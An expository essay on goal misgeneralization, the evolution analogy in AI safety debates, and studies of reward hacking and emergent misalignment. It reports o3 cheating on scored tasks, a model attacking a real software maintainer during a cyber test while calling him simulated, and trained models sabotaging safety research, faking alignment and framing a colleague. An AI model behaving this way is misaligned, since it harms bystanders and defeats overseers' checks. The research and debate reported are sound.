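In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in training, much as the reversing program relies on descending order. Suppose a model is trained to tell cows from camels using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A model that looks only at the colour of the ground gets every training photograph right but mislabels a cow on a beach. Kumar and colleagues describe a less obvious case, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. The network appeared to have learned the game, but closer study showed that it used many narrow rules, some of which applied only when particular squares were occupied.

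A bias towards simplicity isn't always helpful, because it can favour shortcuts. The colour of the ground is a simpler feature than the shape of a cow, so a learner that prefers simple solutions will tend to recognise cows by the ground.

Evolved controllers take shortcuts as well. Lehman and colleagues describe networks that Kai Olav Ellefsen evolved to learn which foods were safe and which were poisonous. Safe and poisonous foods happened to alternate, so a network could score well by eating every other item, without learning anything about the foods. This strategy would fail if the foods came in any other order.

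### A coin at the end of every level

In reinforcement learning, an agent that has learned a shortcut can look as if it is pursuing a different goal. The standard example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and monsters, and is rewarded only for collecting a coin at the far right.

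In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels of this kind and then moved the coin to a random place. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but they often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct in every training level, but running to the end had earned the same 10 points as going for the coin, so the score gave no basis for selecting one over the other.

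*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this from capability misgeneralisation, in which an agent becomes incompetent in a new situation, for example by falling into the first pit of an unfamiliar level. Better skills fix incompetence but can make the effects of a wrong goal worse. A more skilful CoinRun agent with the wrong goal reaches the end of the level more reliably but still doesn't collect the coin.

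More training levels don't help if the coin is always in the same place. *CoinRun* (2023) reports the same failure after training on 100,000 levels, as expected from the ratio above, since both goals fit every level. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels, and the larger the share of these levels, the less often the agents ignored the coin.

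In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the coin's position didn't need to vary much during training. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. It was apparently enough that running to the end no longer guaranteed the reward.

Levels that distinguish the two goals may not be enough if they are very rare. Suppose the coin is elsewhere in 1% of levels, and an agent that runs to the end always misses it there. That agent still averages 9.9 points out of 10, so learning to look for the coin gains only 0.1. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can produce the wrong goal in this way. It proposes concentrating training on the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In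 the example, the agent falls 10 points short on the rare levels and zero on the rest, so training would focus on the rare ones. The paper proves that this approach resists the problem, but it still needs a source of levels that includes the rare ones.

Shah and colleagues describe several other cases. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and could learn the order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and kept losing points. In another, an agent collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. It was trained on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always around, and in longer episodes it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone.

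Another of their cases involved no reward. The researchers gave the language model Gopher a prompt with a few examples of asking for the values of unknown variables and then working out a sum. When a new sum had no unknowns, Gopher often asked a needless question before answering. Every example in the prompt had contained an unknown, so "ask, then answer" fitted them as well as "ask if something is missing". As in CoinRun, the model followed an unintended rule that fitted ambiguous examples, although here its parameters never changed.

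These are all individual demonstrations, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which goal an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a prediction problem. It tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines, many with several stages, in over 250 unfamiliar environments each. It also notes that little is known about how the order of training stages affects the goal an agent ends up with.

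### What makes a learner generalise as intended

The most dependable way to rule out a shortcut, with any learning method, is to include cases in which it fails. If one shuffled list is added to nine descending ones, the reversing program loses a point and a real sort would beat it in any tournament that included both. But the population has to contain a real sort first. Until then, nine out of ten may well remain the best score, and a network trained on the same lists may also get stuck there. The designer also has to think of the shortcut, or vary the cases so widely that few shortcuts work on all of them. Regularities such as Ellefsen's alternating foods and the position of the coin are easy to overlook because they aren't part of the goal.

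When several solutions score equally well on the training cases, the learner's bias determines which one it learns. Designers can influence this bias through the architecture, the instruction set or an added penalty. Mingard and colleagues found that adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response from each small patch of an image, made the most accurate labelling more likely under both gradient descent and random sampling. No bias is right for every task. If the task is to sort lists, a preference for short programs helps by favouring a real sort over a table of answers, but it hurts when a program that only reverses the list scores just as well, because that program is shorter still.

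Prior knowledge is a more specific kind of bias. Someone playing CoinRun for the first time would probably guess that the coin matters because coins matter in other games, but nothing in the training levels alone would suggest this. An agent can also get some of the missing information without any reward. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving reward information there, and then pursued the coin correctly. It could at least have learned from those levels that the coin and the end of the level were separate.

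Which solution a method learns probably depends more on its prior knowledge than on its update rule. Genetic programming that starts from random trees has no information about sorting beyond what its instructions provide, so in the earlier example it is millions of times more likely to find reversal than a real sort. A language model has been trained on thousands of sorting programs, and when asked for a function called "sort", it will usually write a real one at the first attempt, even if all the test lists are descending. That advantage is the same whether evolution, best-of-n or policy gradient then selects among its programs. It lasts only as long as the score doesn't favour another solution. If the scorer gave the reversing program an extra point for speed, selection would favour reversal.

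## The comparison with human evolution

CoinRun agents learned to run to the end of the level because that had always earned the reward. A well-known argument in AI safety is that something similar happened to people. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced a species that uses contraception. If gradient descent works like natural selection, an AI trained on one objective may also end up pursuing another.

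### The premises

The usual vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search. A training process is an optimiser, and the model it produces may be one too. If it is, training selects the model by a base objective, and the model selects its actions by a mesa-objective. Because training selects the model only by its behaviour, the two objectives can differ as long as they lead to the same behaviour in training.

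Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an illustration, calling it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. To a first approximation, natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, meaning success at spreading one's genes through one's own offspring and those of relatives. Unlike plants, which only carry out responses that selection has shaped, people make plans, and few of those plans aim at spreading their genes.

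Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws a much stronger conclusion in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). His argument has four main premises:

1. Natural selection optimised human ancestors very strictly for one simple thing, genetic fitness.
2. People don't pursue fitness as such.
3. The mismatch became serious only late, when people had become capable enough to invent things like modern contraception.
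4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection closely enough to have the same result.

He concludes that training hard on an exact loss function doesn't produce an AI that keeps pursuing that function in new situations. He also expects abilities to carry over to new situations better than goals do. Training can correct a false belief because the belief leads to failed predictions, but nothing corrects a goal that fits the objective on every training case and differs from it elsewhere.

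Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeat the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they conclude that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Soares gave the version about food on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat well, but after they invented fast food, the small difference between what they wanted and what was good for them became large. The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), paraphrases the general claim that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind does little to help predict what it will want elsewhere. For example, it would have been hard to predict that people would like sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy.

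### Whether fitness is a goal

One objection to the comparison is that nobody set fitness as a goal. The blogger peralice raises it in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), and a commenter there replies that gradient descent has no goals either. Soares had accepted the point in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) but did not find it reassuring, because an AI might likewise consider human wishes too incoherent to count as goals.

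The commenter is right that a process can favour some outcomes without wanting them. But natural selection has no designer, so it has no intended goal apart from the score and no specification gap. Human evolution therefore has no counterpart to GenProg's empty list or to a kernel that does work the timer doesn't measure. The comparison applies only to failures where the objective is right but the learner acquires a different goal.

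### Whether people fail at it

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that humans are a great success by evolution's standard. He estimates that they have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. If intelligence regularly led species to stop reproducing, he would expect to find ruins left by intelligent species that had died out.

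Commenters reply that selection favours genes whose share of the population grows, whatever the total number of individuals. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) suggests that the two sides are talking about different things, since humanity as a whole is numerous but most individuals don't try to spread their own genes. Both observations are true, and the large population shows that learners with other goals can still score well.

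In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm banks have to pay donors, whereas a person who cared about fitness would pay the bank. In the most industrialised regions, births per woman fell from about three or four in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023. The timing in Yudkowsky's account is less certain because, as Cannell notes, forms of contraception go back at least 5,000 years.

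Another of their examples is weaker. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery and makes the child immune to disease. They argue that most parents would be delighted, so people don't care about their genes. Peralice answers that selection acts on inherited traits, whatever molecule carries them. Otherwise animals would fill their cells with spare copies of their DNA, which would take very few resources. If the treated children could pass on their parents' traits, the parents would have lost little in evolutionary terms. The sperm bank example avoids this problem because donating would spread traits as well as molecules.

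People clearly don't maximise fitness. Soares separates that modest claim from a more controversial one, that the future would go badly if AIs cared about goodness only in the way people care about fitness. His reason for the second claim is that a mismatch tends to grow as a learner gains more options. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that evolved preferences are mostly ordinary, since people like ice cream but have no taste for jet fuel. Food supports both sides, because most of what people enjoy eating still nourishes them, but sucralose tastes sweet and provides almost no nourishment.

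### Selecting genomes and adjusting brains

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attacks the likeness between natural selection and gradient descent. Selection changes genomes. A genome builds a brain with certain rewards, such as pleasure in sweetness, and the brain then learns from its surroundings. If $g$ is the genome, $E$ the environment and $L$ the process of growing up and learning, the adult brain is

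$$\theta = L(g, E).$$

Selection can change $\theta$ only by changing $g$, and it does so once a generation. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, and selection corrects none of them during that time. Gradient descent adjusts $\theta$ directly, so it can change the parts of $\theta$ that produced an unwanted action soon after the action occurs in training.

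The formula also shows why Pope thinks the human case is a poor example of a trained system failing in a new environment. A person born today has much the same genome as an ancestral human but grows up in a different environment, $E'$, and so develops a different brain, $L(g, E')$. Pope compares this to two separate training runs. In CoinRun, by contrast, the same agent played both the old levels and the new ones, which is closer to what worries people about AI.

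Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection. He predicted that critics would say gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck than evolution, and replied that they were discounting the only known case of an outer optimisation process producing general intelligence. That is a good reason to study human evolution, but it doesn't show that the causes at work in human evolution are present in AI training.

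Zvi Mowshowitz replies more generally in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Pope had argued that nobody should cite a human development in forecasts about AI if its mechanism is known and doesn't apply to AI. Mowshowitz thinks this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. A rejoinder defends Pope's example of a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have nothing to learn from those explosions, however similar their cars look. The example is fair if Pope has found the whole cause, but human evolution could have gone wrong for several reasons, only some of them specific to genomes.

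Hubinger and colleagues offer reasons of both kinds. One is that early humans couldn't learn about DNA or see how their actions affected their fitness. To make them care about fitness, the genome would have had to contain a model of the whole subject, whereas a liking for food or a dislike of pain takes much less information. This reason is largely specific to evolution, since a language model can read about its developers' goals, though that doesn't guarantee it will adopt them.

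Another reason evolution favoured proxies for fitness is that they save computation. A child who cared only about fitness would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing 20 years later. Pain makes this calculation unnecessary. Gradient descent could favour proxies for the same reason if they helped a model make better decisions with limited computation. A system without a genome can also learn a proxy because its training cases don't distinguish the objective from something that accompanies it, as happened in CoinRun.

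In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the bottleneck matters and argue that AI is more dangerous without it. A human genome holds about 750 megabytes, too little for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so building people who were actually friendly was a simpler way to make them seem friendly. The language model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up over 1,000 times as much space at 16 bits each, so gradient descent has room for a vast number of ways to appear friendly without being so. This is plausible, but it changes the argument. If the trouble comes from a difference between the two processes, the human outcome can't also be used as evidence of what similar processes do.

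In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman thinks deep learning is more like evolution than like human learning. Deep learning has separate phases for training and use, requires far more text than a person ever reads, and lacks the human ability to pick up a skill from a few examples. These are real similarities to evolution in how much data learning takes and when it happens. But whether the score acts directly on the system that has the goals matters more for the argument about goals, and Pope's distinction holds on that point.

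### Natural selection and genetic programming

In genetic programming, a designer writes the scoring rule and usually keeps it fixed. A program that sorts nine test lists correctly scores nine, whatever the other programs in the population do. In nature, the same trait can help in one environment and harm in another. Dark wings, for example, hide a moth on a sooty tree but expose it on a clean one.

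A commenter on Cannell's essay describes a gene that shows another difference. It helps its carriers have more offspring than their neighbours, but each copy slightly reduces everybody's number. Suppose carriers always have 10% more offspring than non-carriers, while everybody's number falls in proportion to how common the gene is, by 30% once all have it. The gene goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 97 generations. If the population was stable without the gene, it shrinks throughout, and by the end it is losing 23% a generation. The species may die out even though selection has worked normally. With a fixed score, a program can't win by lowering its rivals' scores unless it tampers with the scorer.

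Genetic programming is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection in that people choose the score. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes the same comparison for AI training, since developers choose the training data and the rewards. Dogs are an encouraging example in some ways, because they have lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack people unprompted. But the essay acknowledges that a superintelligent dog might prefer to replace people with ideal owners. Breeding also acts through genomes, so dogs and humans share this weakness as evidence about gradient descent.

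The larger difference is that an evolved program usually doesn't learn while it runs. A program that reverses its input will reverse every list it receives. It has no rewards of its own and never revises its methods, so it can't acquire a goal that didn't come from selection. Its failure on a shuffled list comes from the choice of training lists, not from an inner learner. Genetic programming can in principle evolve a program that searches or learns, but most of the programs in the repair and sorting experiments did neither.

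### Set-ups that fit the comparison better

A closer match to human evolution would be a system that evolves a reward function. Each candidate is a rule for assigning rewards, and a new agent learns from scratch under each rule. The evolutionary process scores the rule by what the agent achieves, then discards the agent.

Suppose the agent lives for 1,000 steps, and the outer score is the energy it gets from berries. Every red object in its world is a berry, but the energy arrives long after the agent has eaten. Under a rule that rewards energy, the agent takes 500 steps to learn what to eat and then finds a berry every ten steps, for a total of 50. Under a rule that rewards touching red things, it learns in 50 steps and then finds berries at the same rate, for a total of 95. Evolution therefore favours the second rule, although colour is not part of the outer score. In a new world full of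 red pebbles, a new agent with the same rule would learn to collect pebbles, and the better it learned, the more it would collect. This is a simple version of the sucralose problem, and it would persist until the outer process started scoring rules in the new world.

Evolving a learning rule, which determines how experience changes an agent, has the same two levels as human evolution, but evolution strategies don't, because they adjust a model's parameters directly.

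| Process | What the score changes | What learns in between |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Genomes | A brain, over a lifetime |
| Evolving a reward function or learning rule | The function or rule | An agent that starts from scratch |
| Training a model that learns during each task | The model's parameters | The same model, until the task ends |
| Genetic programming | Programs | Usually nothing |
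| Evolution strategies, ordinary gradient descent | The model's parameters | Usually nothing |

A model that learns during each task is an intermediate case. It may develop its own way of judging progress, as a brain does, but training still changes its parameters directly rather than through a genome. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes discusses this kind of arrangement, in which an outer algorithm such as gradient descent searches for an inner one, as evolution found the algorithm of the brain. He argues that people are unlikely to develop human-level AI that way.

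Existing two-level systems also divide computation between the levels far less unevenly than human evolution did. Pope cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, which used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner level as on the outer. Later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner computation. Pope doubts that developers will ever find it efficient to give the inner level billions of times more computation than the outer, as evolution did.

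### How much one case can show

Human evolution refutes the idea that strong selection for an objective must produce a learner that wants that objective, as even peralice accepts. But it is weak evidence of how often selection fails to produce one. Suppose one theory is that any powerful training process tends to produce learners with other goals, and a rival theory is that this happens mainly when the score can affect the learner only through something like a genome. Both predict what happened to humans, so the human case gives no reason to prefer either. The billions of people alive don't add evidence, because they all come from the same evolutionary history.

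Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an extended metaphor instead of a theory that data could prove wrong. That is a reasonable criticism of using evolution to predict what a superhuman AI would do, but researchers could test the disputed premise about genomes. They could train some agents directly on energy and others under evolved rewards in the same berry worlds, then add red pebbles. If the agents trained directly on energy went for the pebbles as often as the others, Pope's distinction would matter less than he thinks. Peralice argues that even poor direct evidence about AI systems now outweighs any argument from evolution.

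## Misunderstanding a goal and disregarding it

People who understand natural selection still use contraception, because knowing what selection favours doesn't make anyone want it. An AI system might likewise represent its designers' goal accurately without pursuing it. Language models can often explain what a user wants, so when one exploits a faulty scorer, the cause may not be a misunderstanding of the goal.

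### Three learners that return an empty list

Suppose three learners all return an empty list when they should sort, and the scorer accepts it because no number is out of order.

An evolved program that was meant to sort a list returns an empty one because selection copied code that does so. Nothing in that code represents sorting or the person who wants it done.

Another agent has learned the wrong goal, which is to leave no number out of order, and has found that deleting every number achieves it. If it couldn't delete them, it might turn every number into zero instead. It pursues its goal competently, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran past the coin, but the goal doesn't include keeping the numbers.

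The last case is a language model that can explain that sorting a list keeps every number and that an empty list is useless, but returns an empty list anyway because it will pass the test.

These failures need different corrections. The evolved program can't process an explanation, so the designer has to change the scorer or the program. The agent needs training in situations where pursuing its learned goal earns a different reward from pursuing the intended one. The language model already has the explanation, so repeating it may not help.

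It is hard to tell which kind of learner a real model is, because a correct answer to a question doesn't show that the same knowledge influenced the model's earlier behaviour. Some evidence comes from inside the network. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on coding problems and let the models rewrite the tests. They also wanted a measure of shortcut-taking, so they used 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding, in which one sentence of each pair involved an illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the difference in the network's internal activity between the two sentences to get a "shortcut direction".

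They then measured how far the model's activity during each coding attempt lay along that direction. A randomly chosen cheating attempt scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one 97% of the time. For unrelated directions, such as formality, the figure was 51% to 57%, close to chance. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the direction. The models apparently had a general representation of shortcuts before they learned to cheat, and training changed how often they took shortcuts. This doesn't show that the models knew anybody would object.

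### Whether intelligence corrects a bad goal

An older dispute concerns a machine programmed to maximise human pleasure that decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. In 2014, Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* dismissed such scenarios as logically incoherent. Loosemore argued that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would understand people well enough to see that nobody meant this by pleasure. To go ahead, it would have to treat one conclusion as beyond question while everything else it knew showed that the conclusion was mistaken. A machine that reasoned like that would probably fail at much else and so pose little danger. Loosemore's longer essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, adds that the machine would most likely notice the incoherence in its design and modify itself to be more stable, and probably safer.

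Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with MIRI, answered an earlier version of this argument in his 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". He agreed that a very intelligent machine would know what its programmers meant, but argued that it would act on the goal they had actually given it. It would treat their real wishes as one more fact about the world, useful for predicting what they might do. It could recognise their mistake and have no reason to correct it.

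The two arguments assume different designs. Suppose a machine chooses the action $a$ with the highest value $U(a)$, where $U$ is a fixed formula, and uses its knowledge of people only to predict what each action will lead to. Better knowledge improves its predictions but doesn't change $U$. Bensinger is right about this machine. Greater intelligence wouldn't resolve a conflict between $U$ and its makers' wishes, because that conflict isn't a contradiction in the machine's reasoning.

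Loosemore had in mind a system with no separate formula for its goal, in which many weak pieces of evidence jointly determine what every idea means, including the goal. Such a system could correct a misreading of "pleasure" as it would a misreading of any other word. His argument is strongest for systems that receive their goals as instructions to interpret, such as current language models, which don't suggest drugging the guests when someone asks them to make a party more fun.

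Critics of Bensinger point out that nobody writes a formula for a language model's goals by hand. Some add that these models carry out the intended meaning of most requests, which is evidence about their goals as well as their knowledge. This is a fair point about ordinary requests, but reinforcement learning also rewards the models for passing tests, and training doesn't guarantee that a model will act on its understanding of a request when it can pass a test another way. Neither argument can establish how often a trained network understands a request but does something else.

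### Asking a model whether it cheated

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes its tests of OpenAI's model o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It wrote code that found and returned the answer the scorer had already computed. METR asked it ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted. The same model may therefore disregard the user's intention in one task and misunderstand it in another.

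METR also tested whether clearer instructions would reduce cheating. It took a task on which o3 often cheated, added one of four instructions to the prompt, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to hack the reward had almost no effect. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so the results can't be used to rank the instructions. METR also acknowledges that o3 could probably tell the scenario was artificial.

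METR contrasts o3 with the agent that drove its boat in circles, which had no general knowledge of what the game's objects stood for or what its designers wanted. The boat agent couldn't have known that it was exploiting a faulty reward, but o3 could at least recognise the exploit afterwards. That doesn't show whether o3 considered the user's intention while planning, since a person can also overlook an objection while working and see it at once when somebody raises it.

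METR suggests that its tasks are more like those developers use to train models to get high scores than those they use to train models to follow a user's wishes. If so, each kind of training may have the stronger influence on tasks like its own. The tests gave o3 no reward, so any habit of cheating must have come from earlier training.

### Telling a model that its target was real

A more controlled experiment followed an incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI had left internet access on when it asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model tried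 to attack a software maintainer who had no part in the test, while describing this person as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model could have attacked because it mistook real people for simulated ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by restarting the model from just before the attack. Models on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers edited that summary. They removed wording that called real people simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unconnected person and that the internet was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied the results of its actions so that nothing reached the outside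 world. Separately, the researchers gave the model the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. If a mistaken belief had been the whole cause, correcting it should have prevented at least some of the attacks.

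The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly prohibited attacking. Mythos 5 now attacked in three of 25 runs, which is still alarming but far fewer than the earlier 25 of 25. The direct prohibition therefore changed the model's behaviour much more than facts from which it could have inferred the same prohibition. In METR's tests, by contrast, telling o3 not to cheat had little effect, although the models, tasks and wording also differed.

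Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked under conditions where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This mismatch between answers and actions depends partly on the question, and was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

The replay also shows why "disregarding" can be too simple a description. Only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In the rest, the model may have had the relevant knowledge without applying it. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it cited the project's instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons they found supported calling the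 maintainer simulated, whereas careless errors should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. In the runs with 16 clarifications, the model also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it continued with the task.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions allowed them to finish their tasks, but they had no access to the training details that could confirm it. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. This is a problem for Loosemore's argument, which relied on a machine's reasoning to expose a bad plan, because here the reasoning seems to have protected one. Mythos 5 also doesn't quite match Bensinger's genie, which keeps an accurate view of what people want and ignores it. Mythos 5's view of the situation shifted to suit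 the task, and a direct prohibition usually stopped it.

### What a model learns from cheating

Training on faulty tests might also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from training on something narrow. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported it after a model learned to reward hack. They told the model about a few exploits, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents such as invented news articles. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where the exploits worked. One exploit was to end the program before any test ran.

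Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to passing code checks. It cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and pretended to accept its training goals. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but misbehaved much less in the other tests.

Giving such permission during training is called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) also used it in supervised learning. For example, when the training examples hard-coded the answers, they added an instruction to do so. The developer leaves the instruction out once the model is in use. The idea is that the instruction accounts for the bad behaviour during training, so training is less likely to make the model behave that way in general.

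Later studies with openly available models got mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models on competition programming problems. Most learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The worst run averaged 14.8% across six tests of misbehaviour, mostly because of one test in which the model could frame a human colleague to expand its own role. It did so 71% of the time, and it misbehaved 3.6% of the time on average in the other five tests. Giving the models permission to cheat did not clearly reduce misbehaviour. Average misbehaviour was highest with a prompt that asked the model to hack, but Golechha and colleagues say the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much.

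*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and prompts that mentioned the exploits. On a score combining ten measures of misbehaviour, the five runs without permission to cheat ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that had permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

They also tried giving the permission before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to endorse this view, defended it in debate and judged its own cheating more favourably. Yet after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models trained without the documents. Some misbehaviour had appeared before reinforcement learning, but most measures of it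 rose only afterwards. The model's stated opinion therefore poorly predicted what it would learn from cheating.

Documents influenced later learning in another case, where Jose and Stastny trained the model on texts linking reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences. Learning to cheat then made the model reason that way more often about unrelated ethical questions. They suggest that the documents could create a new association but couldn't override an existing one between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model and one set of tasks.

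Yudelson and Ivanov present the main challenge in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of tasks with exploitable scoring, without telling them about the exploits. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. They also cheated more in unfamiliar settings, including a chess environment. But both showed almost no wider misbehaviour on the six tests from the original study, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed even before training. When the researchers then told the models during training that cheating was evil, cheating fell and then rose again, still without wider misbehaviour.

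| Study | Models | How they learned of the exploits | Wider misbehaviour | Effect of permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Prompt or documents | Strong | Large reduction |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Prompt, documents or both | Inconsistent | Unclear |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Prompt, in some runs also documents | Clear | Large reduction |
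| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi K2.5 | By trying things in training | Almost none | Not tested |

Both models in the last row became broadly misaligned after supervised training on insecure code, so they aren't immune. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that varied tasks taught the models a set of separate tricks instead of giving them a general character. They also suggest that documents about reward hacking may lead a model to treat it as a single trait and link it with malice. Jose and Stastny found wider misbehaviour without such documents, so the documents aren't necessary, but the hints in their prompts may have had a similar effect. Weaker training is another possible explanation.

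The success of inoculation is also less certain than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave this kind of misbehaviour in place but hidden except in particular contexts. A model that passes ordinary tests may still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data.

### Why an evolved program doesn't spread its cheating

A toy model shows how cheating can spread through a network. Suppose the log-odds of cheating on a coding task are $u+v$, where $u$ affects misbehavior on all tasks and $v$ affects only coding. The log-odds of misbehaving on other tasks are $u-3$. If $u$ and $v$ both start at −2, the model cheats on coding 1.8% of the time and misbehaves on other tasks 0.7% of the time.

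Reinforcement learning now raises the probability of cheating to 98%, which corresponds to log-odds of 4. Cheating depends equally on $u$ and $v$, so the gradient raises both to 2. Misbehaviour elsewhere rises to 27%, although training never rewarded it.

Now suppose a prompt that permits cheating adds a further 6 to the log-odds of cheating on coding tasks, through a parameter that matters only when the prompt is present. The model then cheats 88% of the time from the start, so the log-odds need to rise by only 2 for the rate to reach 98%. That increase is shared among three parameters, so $u$ rises to about −1.3 and misbehaviour elsewhere reaches only 1.3%.

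In a real network, the general parameter may have more influence than the narrow one. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) trained models on narrowly harmful data and compared a general solution, in which the model misbehaves everywhere, with a narrow one, in which it misbehaves only on the training task. The general solution achieved a lower loss and held up better when perturbed. The models could learn the narrow solution, but only with an added KL penalty.

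The toy model can't be the whole explanation, though. The models that Jose and Stastny had trained on documents learned to cheat sooner, which suggests that training had to change them less, yet they misbehaved more elsewhere. How much a model misbehaves elsewhere seems to depend on what it associates with cheating as well as on how much training has to change it.

GenProg's sorting program has no counterpart to $u$, because it has no general willingness to break rules that selection could strengthen. Selection favoured code that only returns an empty list, so the program will fail on every list but can't start sabotaging research. If evolution produced one program that used the same subroutine for several tasks, a fault in the subroutine could affect them all, but the program would repeat that fault and wouldn't acquire new kinds of misbehaviour.

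Cheating can therefore spread like this only if training uses the score to adjust parameters that many tasks share, so it can't spread through best-of-n or search guided by a language model. Evolution strategies could in principle spread it, as policy gradient and supervised learning do, but none of these studies used evolution strategies. The same faulty test may leave a designer with one bad program if the method only searches for programs, but with a less trustworthy model if it adjusts shared parameters.

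### Knowing an intention and acting on it

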